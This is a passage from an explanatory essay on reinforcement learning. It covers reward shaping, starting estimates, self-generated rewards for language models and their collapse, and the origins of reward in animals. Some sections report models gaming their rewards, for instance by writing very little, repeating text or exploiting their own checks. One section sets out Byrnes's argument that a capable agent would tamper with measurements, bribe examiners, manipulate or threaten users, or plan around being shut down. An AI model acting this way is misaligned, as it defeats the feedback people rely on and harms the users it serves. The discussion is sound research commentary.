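The agent therefore receives a shaping reward step by step, like any other reward, but the shaping reward has no more lasting effect than a starting estimate. Niekum (2010) says in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that shaping rewards can be "learned away", and contrasts them with new reward functions that change the problem.

The chain shows how completely the information can move from the rewards to the starting estimates. Suppose Φ equals the true values, which are 8.1 for A, 9 for B, 10 for C and 0 for the end.

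| Move | Ordinary reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| C to end | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

A learner that starts from zeros and receives the shaped rewards has nothing to learn, because its errors are all zero. Wiewiora's other learner still receives the 10, but it starts with the right values, so its errors are all zero too. Someone who saw only the shaped rewards could not tell this chain from one in which nothing had any value. If B has its second exit, the true values of B and A are 9.5 and 8.55. Using these as potentials gives a shaped reward of 0 for taking the exit and −0.5 for moving to C. The shaped rewards then show which action is better and by how much, but not how good it is to be at B.

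Whoever chose these potentials got the 10 either by knowing the rewards and solving the problem or by making a very lucky guess. Starting estimates can therefore carry information about value, but only about rewards the agent would have met anyway.

### Optimistic starting estimates

Deliberately wrong starting estimates can be useful as well. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, always taking the one with the higher estimate. The first door always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives a reward of 2. If both estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent tries the first door first, that door's estimate rises to 0.5 and the agent never tries the other.

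If both estimates start at 5, every payment is lower than the estimate for its door. The first door's estimate falls to 3, so the agent tries the second door, whose estimate falls to 3.5 and then to 2.75. The agent then goes back to the first door, whose estimate falls to 2. From then on it always chooses the second door, whose estimate approaches 2 from above. The high starting estimates make the agent explore without any random choices.

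Wiewiora reports that when an agent has to find a goal before it can learn anything useful, starting values below the true ones can make the search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the starting values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the search time grows only polynomially.

Optimism also has drawbacks. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, warns that an agent can overrate a situation for a long time, because the situation looks bad only once all the actions available there look bad. Optimism can also fail through bad luck. If the second door gives a reward of either 4 or 0, with equal probability, its average is still 2. But three zeros in a row, a one-in-eight chance, lower its estimate from 5 to 0.625. The first door's estimate never falls below 1, so the agent never returns to the better door.

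Müller and Kudenko tested how much the starting action values matter when the guidance is perfect. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the other, with the true values as its potentials, so the shaped reward was 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. When all action values started at 1, or all at −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. At 1, each action looked worse once tried, so the agent had to try all the others. At −1, even a poor action could look better after one try, and the agent tended to repeat it. Starting at 0 worked quickly, but the agent took a while to settle because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. Starting slightly lower, at −0.01, solved that problem.

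### Starting estimates and Bayesian priors

We can naturally think of a starting estimate as a prior, the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner gives to different hypotheses before seeing the evidence. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir put a prior on reward functions. They combine it with evidence from an expert's actions to work out how probable each reward function is.

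The comparison with Bayesian reasoning is close when the learner averages its rewards. If the learning rate is 1/5 at the first reward, 1/6 at the second and so on, the starting estimate counts as the average of four earlier rewards. After 16 real rewards, it has a fifth of the weight in the current estimate. A Bayesian could reach the same estimate if her uncertainty about the average reward and the random variation in the rewards both followed a bell curve, and she trusted her first guess as much as four observations.

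In general, a Bayesian weighs the prior against the evidence, while a temporal-difference learner gradually replaces its starting estimate at a rate set by α. For example, an agent might be 90 per cent sure that leaving C always gives a reward of 0 and 10 per cent sure that it always gives 10, so it expects a reward of 1. A single reward of 10 rules out the first hypothesis, so a Bayesian's estimate jumps to 10. A temporal-difference learner that starts at 1, with α at 0.1, moves to 1.9. It would also move to 1.9 if rewards at C were known to vary widely and a single 10 was weak evidence, because its table stores the starting estimate but not how sure the designer was of it.

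Priors can also have permanent effects, whereas a learner that keeps getting feedback can recover from any starting estimate. If a prior gives the truth a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Priors can also permanently affect the choice between two reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping. Both functions rank actions the same way, so an expert whose choices depend only on how the actions compare would behave identically under both. Watching her therefore can't change the relative odds set by the prior, however many observations we make.

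### When the start has a lasting effect

Starting estimates can speed up or steer learning, but with enough feedback the agent's final values depend on the rewards. This assumes the earlier conditions for convergence, including that the agent keeps visiting every situation. The agent with the two doors stopped trying the first door when its estimate was 2, so the estimate stays at 2 although the door's reward is only 1. That error is harmless, but an estimate that is too low can do more damage because it may deter the agent from the visit that would correct it. Designers can also use low estimates deliberately. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and starts with −100 for stepping off a cliff, it may avoid the edge for its whole life without ever receiving a reward for doing so.

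Limited learning time can have the same effect even if the agent keeps exploring. Müller and Kudenko repeated their grid task with a reward of −1 for every step, stopping each episode after 250 steps. They shifted the potentials to cancel the step costs, but the potential still had to be 0 wherever an episode stopped, so running out of time brought a large shaping reward. Some runs learned the route very quickly. In others, the agent kept returning to a place where time had run out and still had not learned the task after 250,000 steps. In theory, chance exploration would eventually have led it to the goal often enough to learn the task.

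Function approximation weakens the guarantee further. When Müller and Kudenko used neural networks, the untrained networks gave values mostly between −1 and 1, depending on their random initial weights. The researchers did not try to match their potentials to these values, because training on some situations can change the estimates for others that the agent has never visited. Training may therefore overwrite a designer's estimate for a situation before the agent reaches it.

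The influence of the starting estimates can also grow over time. In the earlier example with a single weight w, an agent that learns only from the first step keeps the right values if w starts at 0. If w starts at 0.01, both estimates grow without limit, and if it starts at −0.01, they fall without limit.

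## Can a learner do without outside feedback?

In every method so far, the rewards that corrected the learner's estimates came from outside the learner. Expert feedback is expensive, and experts can't provide it when none of them knows the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to train AI systems on feedback the systems generate themselves.

### Self-play and self-judgement

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit it with fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go.

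AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself, but the rules of the game determined who won. If the program overrated a position, it would eventually lose from that position, and the loss would lower its estimate. (Samuel's checkers program also played against itself, but it learned mostly by comparing its own scores with one another.) AlphaProof, a later program that writes mathematical proofs, also had an outside check, in the form of a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with that system.

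In self-judgement, the agent also supplies the verdict. Suppose the agent on the chain from A to B to C uses its current estimate of C's value as the reward for leaving C. If the estimate is 4, the reward is 4, the temporal-difference error is 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 0, and the estimate stays at 4. An estimate of 10 or −1,000 would also stay the same. Self-judgement can teach an agent something only if the verdicts contain information that the agent's behaviour doesn't already reflect.

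### Majority votes as rewards

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. On maths questions, the most common of many answers is usually right more often than a single answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this difference as a source of reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves. It doesn't see the correct answers.

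The model first answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. Out of the 64, 32 answers go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The updated model then votes again. Zuo and colleagues tried this on two school mathematics competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC), a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are some of the percentages of correct answers before and after training:

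| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from votes among its own answers as from the correct answers. Training on one set of questions also improved its scores on the others.

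Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and found that, before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9 per cent of the easiest questions right and 36.3 per cent of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2 per cent were right. The model had probably been rambling or failing to give a clear final answer, and voting rewards responses that give one. On the hardest questions its score rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent, and Zuo and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge.

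Wrong labels also did less harm than one might expect. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts produce two 3s, one 7 and seven other numbers, all different. The number 3 wins the vote and becomes the label, but the seven other numbers still correctly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, only 37 per cent of the first labels were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were.

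This second figure can be high even when the rewards teach the model nothing. If a model gets about 13 per cent of its answers right, a rule that always gives a reward of 0 is correct about 87 per cent of the time. In the example, the right answer gets no reward and the only rewarded answer is wrong. The improvement more plausibly comes from the 37 per cent of questions with correct labels.

### How self-judgement sharpens existing answers

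The leading explanation is that such training sharpens a model, making it more confident in the answers it already favours. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this from a standard training objective. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on tasks with checkable answers.) The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. The best new model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With majority voting, r is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the rest. If the winning answer had probability p, its new probability is

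p′ = p e^(1/β) ÷ (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose e^(1/β) is 2, and the model answers 3 with probability 40 per cent and 7 with probability 30 per cent. Each update doubles the odds on 3, so its probability rises to 57, 73, 84 and then 91 per cent, while the probability of 7 falls to about 4 per cent. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so these four updates make the model much more reliable if the answer is 3, but almost eliminate the correct answer if it is 7.

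In actual training, each update goes only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up always giving the first winner, provided that the same answer keeps winning and its probability keeps rising. They extend the analysis to rewards for confidence. One is self-certainty, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a measure of how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform. Others reward the model for concentrating its probability on a few tokens (low entropy) or for giving the whole answer a high probability.

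He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for confidence. They tracked its default answer, the one it gave when it always took the most likely next token. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two cases that improved, the sampled answer with the highest reward was usually correct even though the default answer was not, so the model's confidence contained information that its default answer didn't reflect.

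### When the gains reverse

He and colleagues also trained this model on about 17,000 problems. With majority voting, it at first did at least as well as with the correct answers. Its rewards then kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied the randomness of the answers, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of votes, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

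Rewards for confidence failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model could raise it by writing very little, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. When the reward was for low average entropy, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly. Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the early gains to learning the expected format and the later losses to suppressing uncertain transitional words that help with reasoning. He and colleagues discuss this explanation but doubt that entropy is the underlying cause, because the models that started with higher entropy collapsed sooner.

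Taking more votes helps only if the model's most common answer is correct. If a model answers 3 in 40 per cent of attempts and 7 in 30 per cent, a vote among eight attempts will sometimes pick 7, while a vote among a thousand will almost always pick 3, even if 3 is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the random variation between votes from the bias in what the model would choose with unlimited votes. They conclude that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. The model could give these answers at the same rates whether 3 is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore try only to limit the damage from random variation, and their method matches or beats the strongest rival in 24 of 30 settings.

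*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex problems the majority of answers may share a systematic mistake. It also proves that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about correctness than the answers do. That bound is weak because even a perfect reward satisfies it, since for a given question the answer already determines whether it is correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive labels only when agreement is strong, which guards against narrow majorities but not against wrong answers that most samples share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to correct it.

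He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, but one of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did not collapse. It had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and over 80 per cent of its rewards remained correct throughout. When they used majority voting on the related Qwen2.5-1.5B, the accuracy of its rewards fell almost to zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that models that start out confident never collapse, even in much longer training. It attributes collapse to training on many problems at once, because the updates push the model in a shared direction. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

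This fits another result from He and colleagues, in which the model remained stable over 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more. Collapse therefore seems to depend on the model and the amount of data. Most of these models were small, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger ones. Stability also doesn't mean a model is learning anything new, since it can settle on wrong answers as easily as right ones.

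### Gains that sharpening does not explain

After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average score was more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority votes. Sharpening each answer separately could never have raised the score above that of those votes, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, contrary to the assumption in He and colleagues' proof. The model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from one can change its answer to another.

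This can happen even when the feedback is wrong. He and colleagues trained their small model separately on six problems for which the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its default answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The same two answers had improved when the model trained on those problems directly, so it already leaned towards the right answers, and general sharpening could have been enough to produce the change.

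A stricter test used 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After the first 100 steps every label was wrong, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems left the rest of the model largely intact. That would explain why the model didn't get worse, but it doesn't account for the improvement. The model may have learned to reach a definite answer more often, which wrong labels can encourage too. Higher test scores are therefore weak evidence that the feedback was accurate, unless the experiment compares it with feedback known to be wrong.

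The strongest case for going beyond sharpening comes from tasks where checking is easier than answering. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. He et al. trained two small models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own check of its solution as the reward. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the models began to exploit weaknesses in them. The checks' accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, succeeded with only one of the two wordings of the request to check. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80.

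He and colleagues count this as external feedback because arithmetic doesn't depend on the model. But the model still judges the solutions, so this is also self-judgement. The puzzle states the target, and the model can already do enough arithmetic to check whether a solution reaches it, so it can use its ability to check to improve its ability to solve. This does more than sharpen the model towards the solutions it was already most likely to produce, but it would be hard to repeat for a question such as whether an outcome is fair, where checking an answer may be as difficult as finding one.

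### An internal model of a caregiver's approval

A learner can also store outside feedback and use it after the source is gone. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that people do this with a caregiver's approval, and they simulate the process on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent could turn or move forward, and each move forward reduced its reward by 0.045. A caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, then left after 6,000 episodes.

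An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square. It started the next phase with what it had learned with the caregiver, but new feedback replaced this. Moving still brought a penalty and no longer led to a reward, so the best policy was to stay put.

Unlike the first agent, a second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a neural network to predict the reward for each action in each situation. After the caregiver left, it used these predictions in place of the rewards and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed.

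The copy also helped in new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then gave them another 6,000 episodes with five. An agent that learned from its internal rewards did better than one that stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of an agent that still received the caregiver's true rewards, although a comparison of ten runs could miss a small difference. The internal rewards may have carried over so well because predicting approval for a single action is easier than working out a whole route.

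In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second agent reached its goal. The second agent could get there only if the learner moved a boulder out of the way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver left only if it had an internal model of her rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if she had rewarded the learner for moving the boulder, it would have treated moving boulders as the goal. A more sophisticated learner would have to work out whether the caregiver approved of an action for its own sake or for what it led to.

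The internal model could also mislead the agent. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square. Its internal rewards rose while it reached fewer goals. If the caregiver had still been there, the lack of reward from her would have exposed the mistake. Each doubling of the number of rewards she gave before leaving reduced the model's average squared error about tenfold.

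### Rewards grounded in the environment

Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn from the consequences of their actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its effects. For example, someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is giving a grounded reward, because the report measures the recipe's result.

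"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that prejudgement, in which people rate an agent's actions without seeing their consequences, limits the agent to strategies its raters can appreciate. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and more answers from the same experts would not have corrected it. It would have needed to test its assumptions against the world.

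Possible grounded rewards include exam results, profits, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels. Since no single measurement would suit every user, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several into one reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination would be adjusted using the user's reports of satisfaction, so that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

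Such measurements avoid the circularity of an agent judging itself, since the agent cannot change someone's pulse by being confident about it. But a heart monitor does not show how much a lower pulse matters compared with an evening with friends. That information has to come from the user's satisfaction.

Steven Byrnes (2025) objects more strongly in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent would find a harmful way to maximise any of these combinations. If the reward includes step counts, the agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If it includes exam results, the agent could bribe the examiner. Letting the user's feedback adjust the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or threaten the user. Byrnes compares the range of possible combinations to a "100-dimensional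 snake pit", where a clever method of choosing doesn't help because every option is bad.

Silver said in an interview that an agent making too many paperclips could notice people's distress and change its goal. Byrnes replies that signs of distress are another measurement the agent could manipulate. Designers can currently turn off an agent that misbehaves and change its reward, but he expects this to stop working once agents can anticipate and plan around it.

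His examples show that the obvious measurements can go wrong, but they don't prove that every combination of measurements must. He invites readers to propose a reward function and promises to find the flaw, though he thinks a safe one probably exists. The risk depends largely on how far the agent can influence its own measurements. An agent that can only suggest recipes may have no better way to earn praise for a cake than to suggest a good one, but an agent that can threaten the person eating the cake can earn the same praise for a bad one.

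## Where does the reward function come from in animals and people?

The artificial agents that Silver and Sutton imagine would get their rewards from measurements that people chose. In a video game, a programmer can feed changes in the score straight to a learning agent. A wild animal has nobody to supply its rewards. It receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, with no separate input for reward, so it has to work out for itself how good each sensation is. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox.

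Part of the puzzle comes from the word "environment". Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner's environment can include parts of the animal itself. The learner is the part of the brain that learns and decides, and the rest of the body, including the circuits that produce the reward signal, is part of its environment. On this view, every reward signal comes from inside the animal, although it also depends on what is outside. For example, the reward from food depends on both the food and how full the animal is.

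This makes the paradox less strange, but it doesn't explain why those circuits respond to some sensations and not to others. Juechems and Summerfield also think this account is harder to apply to people. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian, but it is odd to treat a person's moral convictions as part of her environment.

The activity of dopamine neurons resembles a temporal-difference error. Reward is already one of the terms in that error, so the activity doesn't explain where reward comes from, although some researchers have called these neurons a "reward retina", as if they detected reward the way the eye detects light. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 10 to a thirsty monkey, and nothing follows it. The error is 10 if the monkey did not expect the juice, and 0 once it has learned to expect it. Neither figure explains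 why the juice is worth 10. Some of the brain circuits that signal hunger and fatigue connect to dopamine neurons, so an explanation could start from the body's needs, but it would also have to account for why an animal has those needs and not others.

### Optimal reward functions

The usual answer is that evolution supplied the rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into an exact definition. Take an agent with a particular way of learning, a set of reward functions it could have, and a range of environments it might be born into. Give it one of the reward functions, r, and let it live out a life in an environment drawn at random. Its life produces a history h, and a fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

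r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The agent learns from r during its life and never sees F, which only measures how well that life went. The best r also depends on how the agent learns and how long it lives, so it need not resemble F.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated 6 by 6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and their positions changed from one life to the next. After eating, the agent was not hungry for one step. After drinking, it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A thirsty agent could not eat. Fitness went up by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and water added nothing to it directly.

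The agents used Q-learning and lived for 75,000 steps. Their rewards could depend only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions of this kind, with values between −1 and 1. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 for each step it spent thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty of this kind, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. (The gap between 1.0 and 0.5 may mean little, because the agents were rarely in either of those situations.)

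With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating could learn to drink. But it would have to drink, cross at least five squares and eat before it became thirsty again, and even with no wrong turns it would reach the food in time on at most 59 per cent of attempts. The value of eating would then have to spread back to the water, as the 10 at C spread back to A. The thirst penalty gave the agent a reason to drink straight away. It was not a potential-based shaping reward, so it was not guaranteed to leave the agent's best policy unchanged. With larger penalties, agents drank enough but did not eat often enough.

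Agents did very badly if they received a positive reward when they were not hungry and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues suspect that these agents explored too little. All action values started close to zero, which is optimistic for an agent whose usual reward is −0.05 but not for one whose usual reward is 0.

In another experiment the food was in two boxes. When the agent opened a closed box, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent could eat only on that step, before the food escaped. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing again at each step. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. Of the 54,000 reward functions that Singh and colleagues searched, the best for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was mildly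 rewarding even when they were empty. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and could collect the food as soon as it arrived, whereas agents with the best reward based on fitness still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

The same search produced the rewards for opening boxes and for eating, and the agents had both from the start, though an observer would probably call the first half of such a life play. The reward function stored what was true in every environment, such as that food is found in boxes, while each agent's value estimates stored details specific to its own environment, such as which corners the boxes were in.

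### What evolution leaves unexplained

Singh and colleagues chose both the fitness function and the features that a reward could depend on. In natural selection, nobody has to choose a fitness function, because animals with some reward functions leave more descendants than animals with others. The chain of explanation therefore ends in a fact about reproduction. That fact explains why an animal finds sugar rewarding, but it doesn't show that the animal, or anyone else, ought to care about reproduction.

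Evolution also cannot have given people a reward for becoming a lawyer or finishing a crossword, since neither existed for most of human history. It may instead have given them more general rewards that modern activities happen to provide. There is good evidence for some of these. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, which is how psychologists once thought animals came to like it. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people acquire rewards, Rigoli (2026) adds that very young children in every culture studied seek bonds and shared attention with adults.

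Curiosity and a liking for company could explain a good deal of modern life, but they explain much less about why one person wants to be a lawyer and her equally curious and sociable sister wants to climb mountains. Something that happens during their lives has to account for that difference.

### The slow outer loop

A reward function can also be wrong, and an animal's own learning cannot correct it. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharine, which has no nutritional value. If the animal aims at nourishment, the sweetness is misleading evidence of it, but if the animal aims at sweetness itself, it is getting what it wants.

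Selection could correct the error by changing the reward function in later generations. If saccharine became so common that animals starved on it, those that liked it less would leave more descendants. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that many successful systems have two such levels. A fast inner loop learns from convenient substitutes for success, while a slow outer loop keeps or removes whole learners according to results that are hard to fake. For example, a company can meet all its internal targets and still go bankrupt. On this view, the outer loop plans poorly but is a useful check on better planners that may be pursuing the wrong thing.

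The experiments with food and water suggest how slow the outer loop is. An agent received a reward at every step, but its life of 75,000 steps produced only one fitness score. Trying each of the 3,240 reward functions for a single life would take 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues needed many lives for each because the environments varied. A computer can manage this when there are only four numbers to set. There is far more to set in an animal, and each generation may take years.

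The outer loop, selection, also leaves some errors uncorrected. If one kind of animal finds sweetness rewarding and another finds energy rewarding, both will eat the same things and leave the same number of descendants in a world where all sweet food contains energy and all energy-rich food is sweet. Selection can't favour either until they encounter something like saccharine, which is sweet but provides no energy, and then only if the difference in what they eat affects survival or reproduction. Gwern's hard-to-fake results are therefore ground truth about survival only as far as past environments have tested it.

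### Bodily needs as distances

A more detailed answer begins with the idea that the body has set points, levels of water, food, warmth and so on that it works to maintain. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce the gap between their present state and these levels. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Juechems and Summerfield adopt, uses this gap to calculate reward. The agent keeps track of its internal state, measures the distance δ from that state to its set point, and receives as reward the amount by which the distance falls:

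R = δ(before) − δ(after)

Suppose the set point is 10 for food and 10 for water, and an animal is at 8 for food and 4 for water. It is a little hungry and very thirsty. If distance works as it does on a map, then

δ = √((10 − 8)² + (10 − 4)²) = √40 ≈ 6.32

One unit of water reduces the distance to √29 (about 5.39), for a reward of 0.94. One unit of food would only reduce it to √37 (about 6.08), for a reward of 0.24, so the animal should drink. The next five units of water give rewards of 0.91, 0.87, 0.78, 0.59 and 0.24, and a seventh unit would give a reward of −0.24. Nobody had to set a value for water in advance or add a rule that each further drink is worth less.

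The formula also explains why ordinary reinforcement learning works so well in the laboratory. If the animal had no need of food, each of the six units of water would earn exactly 1, and reward would equal the amount of water. Experimenters usually create this situation by restricting a monkey's water and offering it nothing else. They stop when the monkey is no longer thirsty, which is when the reward given by the formula would begin to differ from the amount of water.

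Rewards of this type are hard to exploit. Without discounting, the rewards between any two moments add up to the total fall in distance, whatever happened in between, so the animal gains nothing by making itself thirsty and then drinking. With γ at 0.9, it would end up worse off, because losing a unit of water gives a reward of −0.96 now, while getting it back a step later gives a discounted reward of only 0.96 × 0.9, or 0.86.

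The sum telescopes just as it did for potential-based shaping. If −δ is the potential, the reward R equals a shaping reward minus (1 − γ) times the new distance. Shaping rewards do not affect which actions are best, so over a life with no fixed end the agent will choose as though its only reward were a penalty at each step, equal to a tenth of its distance from the set point when γ is 0.9. Everything the agent knows about what is good therefore lies in the set point and the way it measures distance.

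The set points and the distance measure could both be different. If the set point for water were 2 instead of 10, the first drink in the example would earn −0.78, and the animal would learn to avoid water. If the animal added up its shortfalls instead of using map distance, one unit of food and one unit of water would each earn 1, and it would have no reason to prefer the drink. Map distance also favours mixtures. When food and water are both at 4, one unit of each earns 1.41, while two units of water earn 1.27.

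Juechems and colleagues looked for this preference for balance by asking people to fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their payment depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of. People gave about equal weight to the size of each offer and to which animal they were short of, and activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. Because the payment rule rewarded balance, the experiment shows that people can pursue balance when it pays, and how the brain may keep track of it, but it is weaker evidence that they value balance when it doesn't pay.

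Experiments on hunger show that the link between a need and a reward is partly learned. Rigoli describes a study in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed one group until they were full. When the lever no longer produced anything, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. The full rats stopped only if pressing still brought food, which let them learn what eating it was like when full, and even then they took a few trials to stop. If they had calculated rewards from their current needs, and had already known what the food did for those needs, they would have stopped at once.

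Other behaviour does not fit set points. Animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and they work hard for electrical brain stimulation, which meets no bodily need. Such findings led most psychologists to give up Hull's claim that all motivation comes from reducing needs. Juechems and Summerfield accept that pleasure alone drives some behaviour, such as taking another bite of dessert when full, and claim only that distance from a desired state explains more than researchers have recently recognised.

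### Goals that act as rewards

*Where does value come from?* makes the larger claim that people form new set points as they learn. These might lie on axes such as financial security, professional status or moral worth, as well as hunger and thirst. On this view, a student who wants to become a lawyer gets a reward from anything that brings her closer to that goal, such as passing an exam. She picks a state to aim for and reduces her distance from it, so she doesn't have to compare every possible future as a planner working through a full decision tree would.

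Experiments suggest that the brain treats progress towards a goal as valuable. In most studies of choice, people pick the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that meets the goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward from goal by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. In three behavioural studies and one brain-imaging study, how well an option fitted the goal mattered more for people's choices and brain activity than how rewarding it was. Frömer and colleagues also found separate signals of expected reward, so goals had not entirely replaced rewards.

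A goal can even give value to something a person has never seen before. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) found in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* that people could learn which actions to take when the only sign of success was a new image. The brain's dopamine circuits responded similarly to these images and to familiar rewards. An earlier version of the paper describes the images as abstract fractals that people saw only once, so they had no chance to associate an image with money or food. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold instructions in mind, seemed to help shape the response.

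Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, measured how much this flexibility impairs learning. People had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, seeing each picture 12 times in a block. In some blocks, they saw "+1" after a correct answer and "+0" after a wrong one. In others, each trial began with two fractals, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct answer brought up the goal image. Both types of feedback showed for certain whether the answer was right, so they contained the same information.

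The 54 people in the first experiment learned better from points than from goal images, even when the goal image stayed the same for the whole block. Their learning got steadily worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four. They had no such trouble recognising the goal image when it appeared, and they only ever had to remember one pair of images at a time. Molinaro and Collins conclude that holding a goal in working memory uses some of the capacity that people need for learning.

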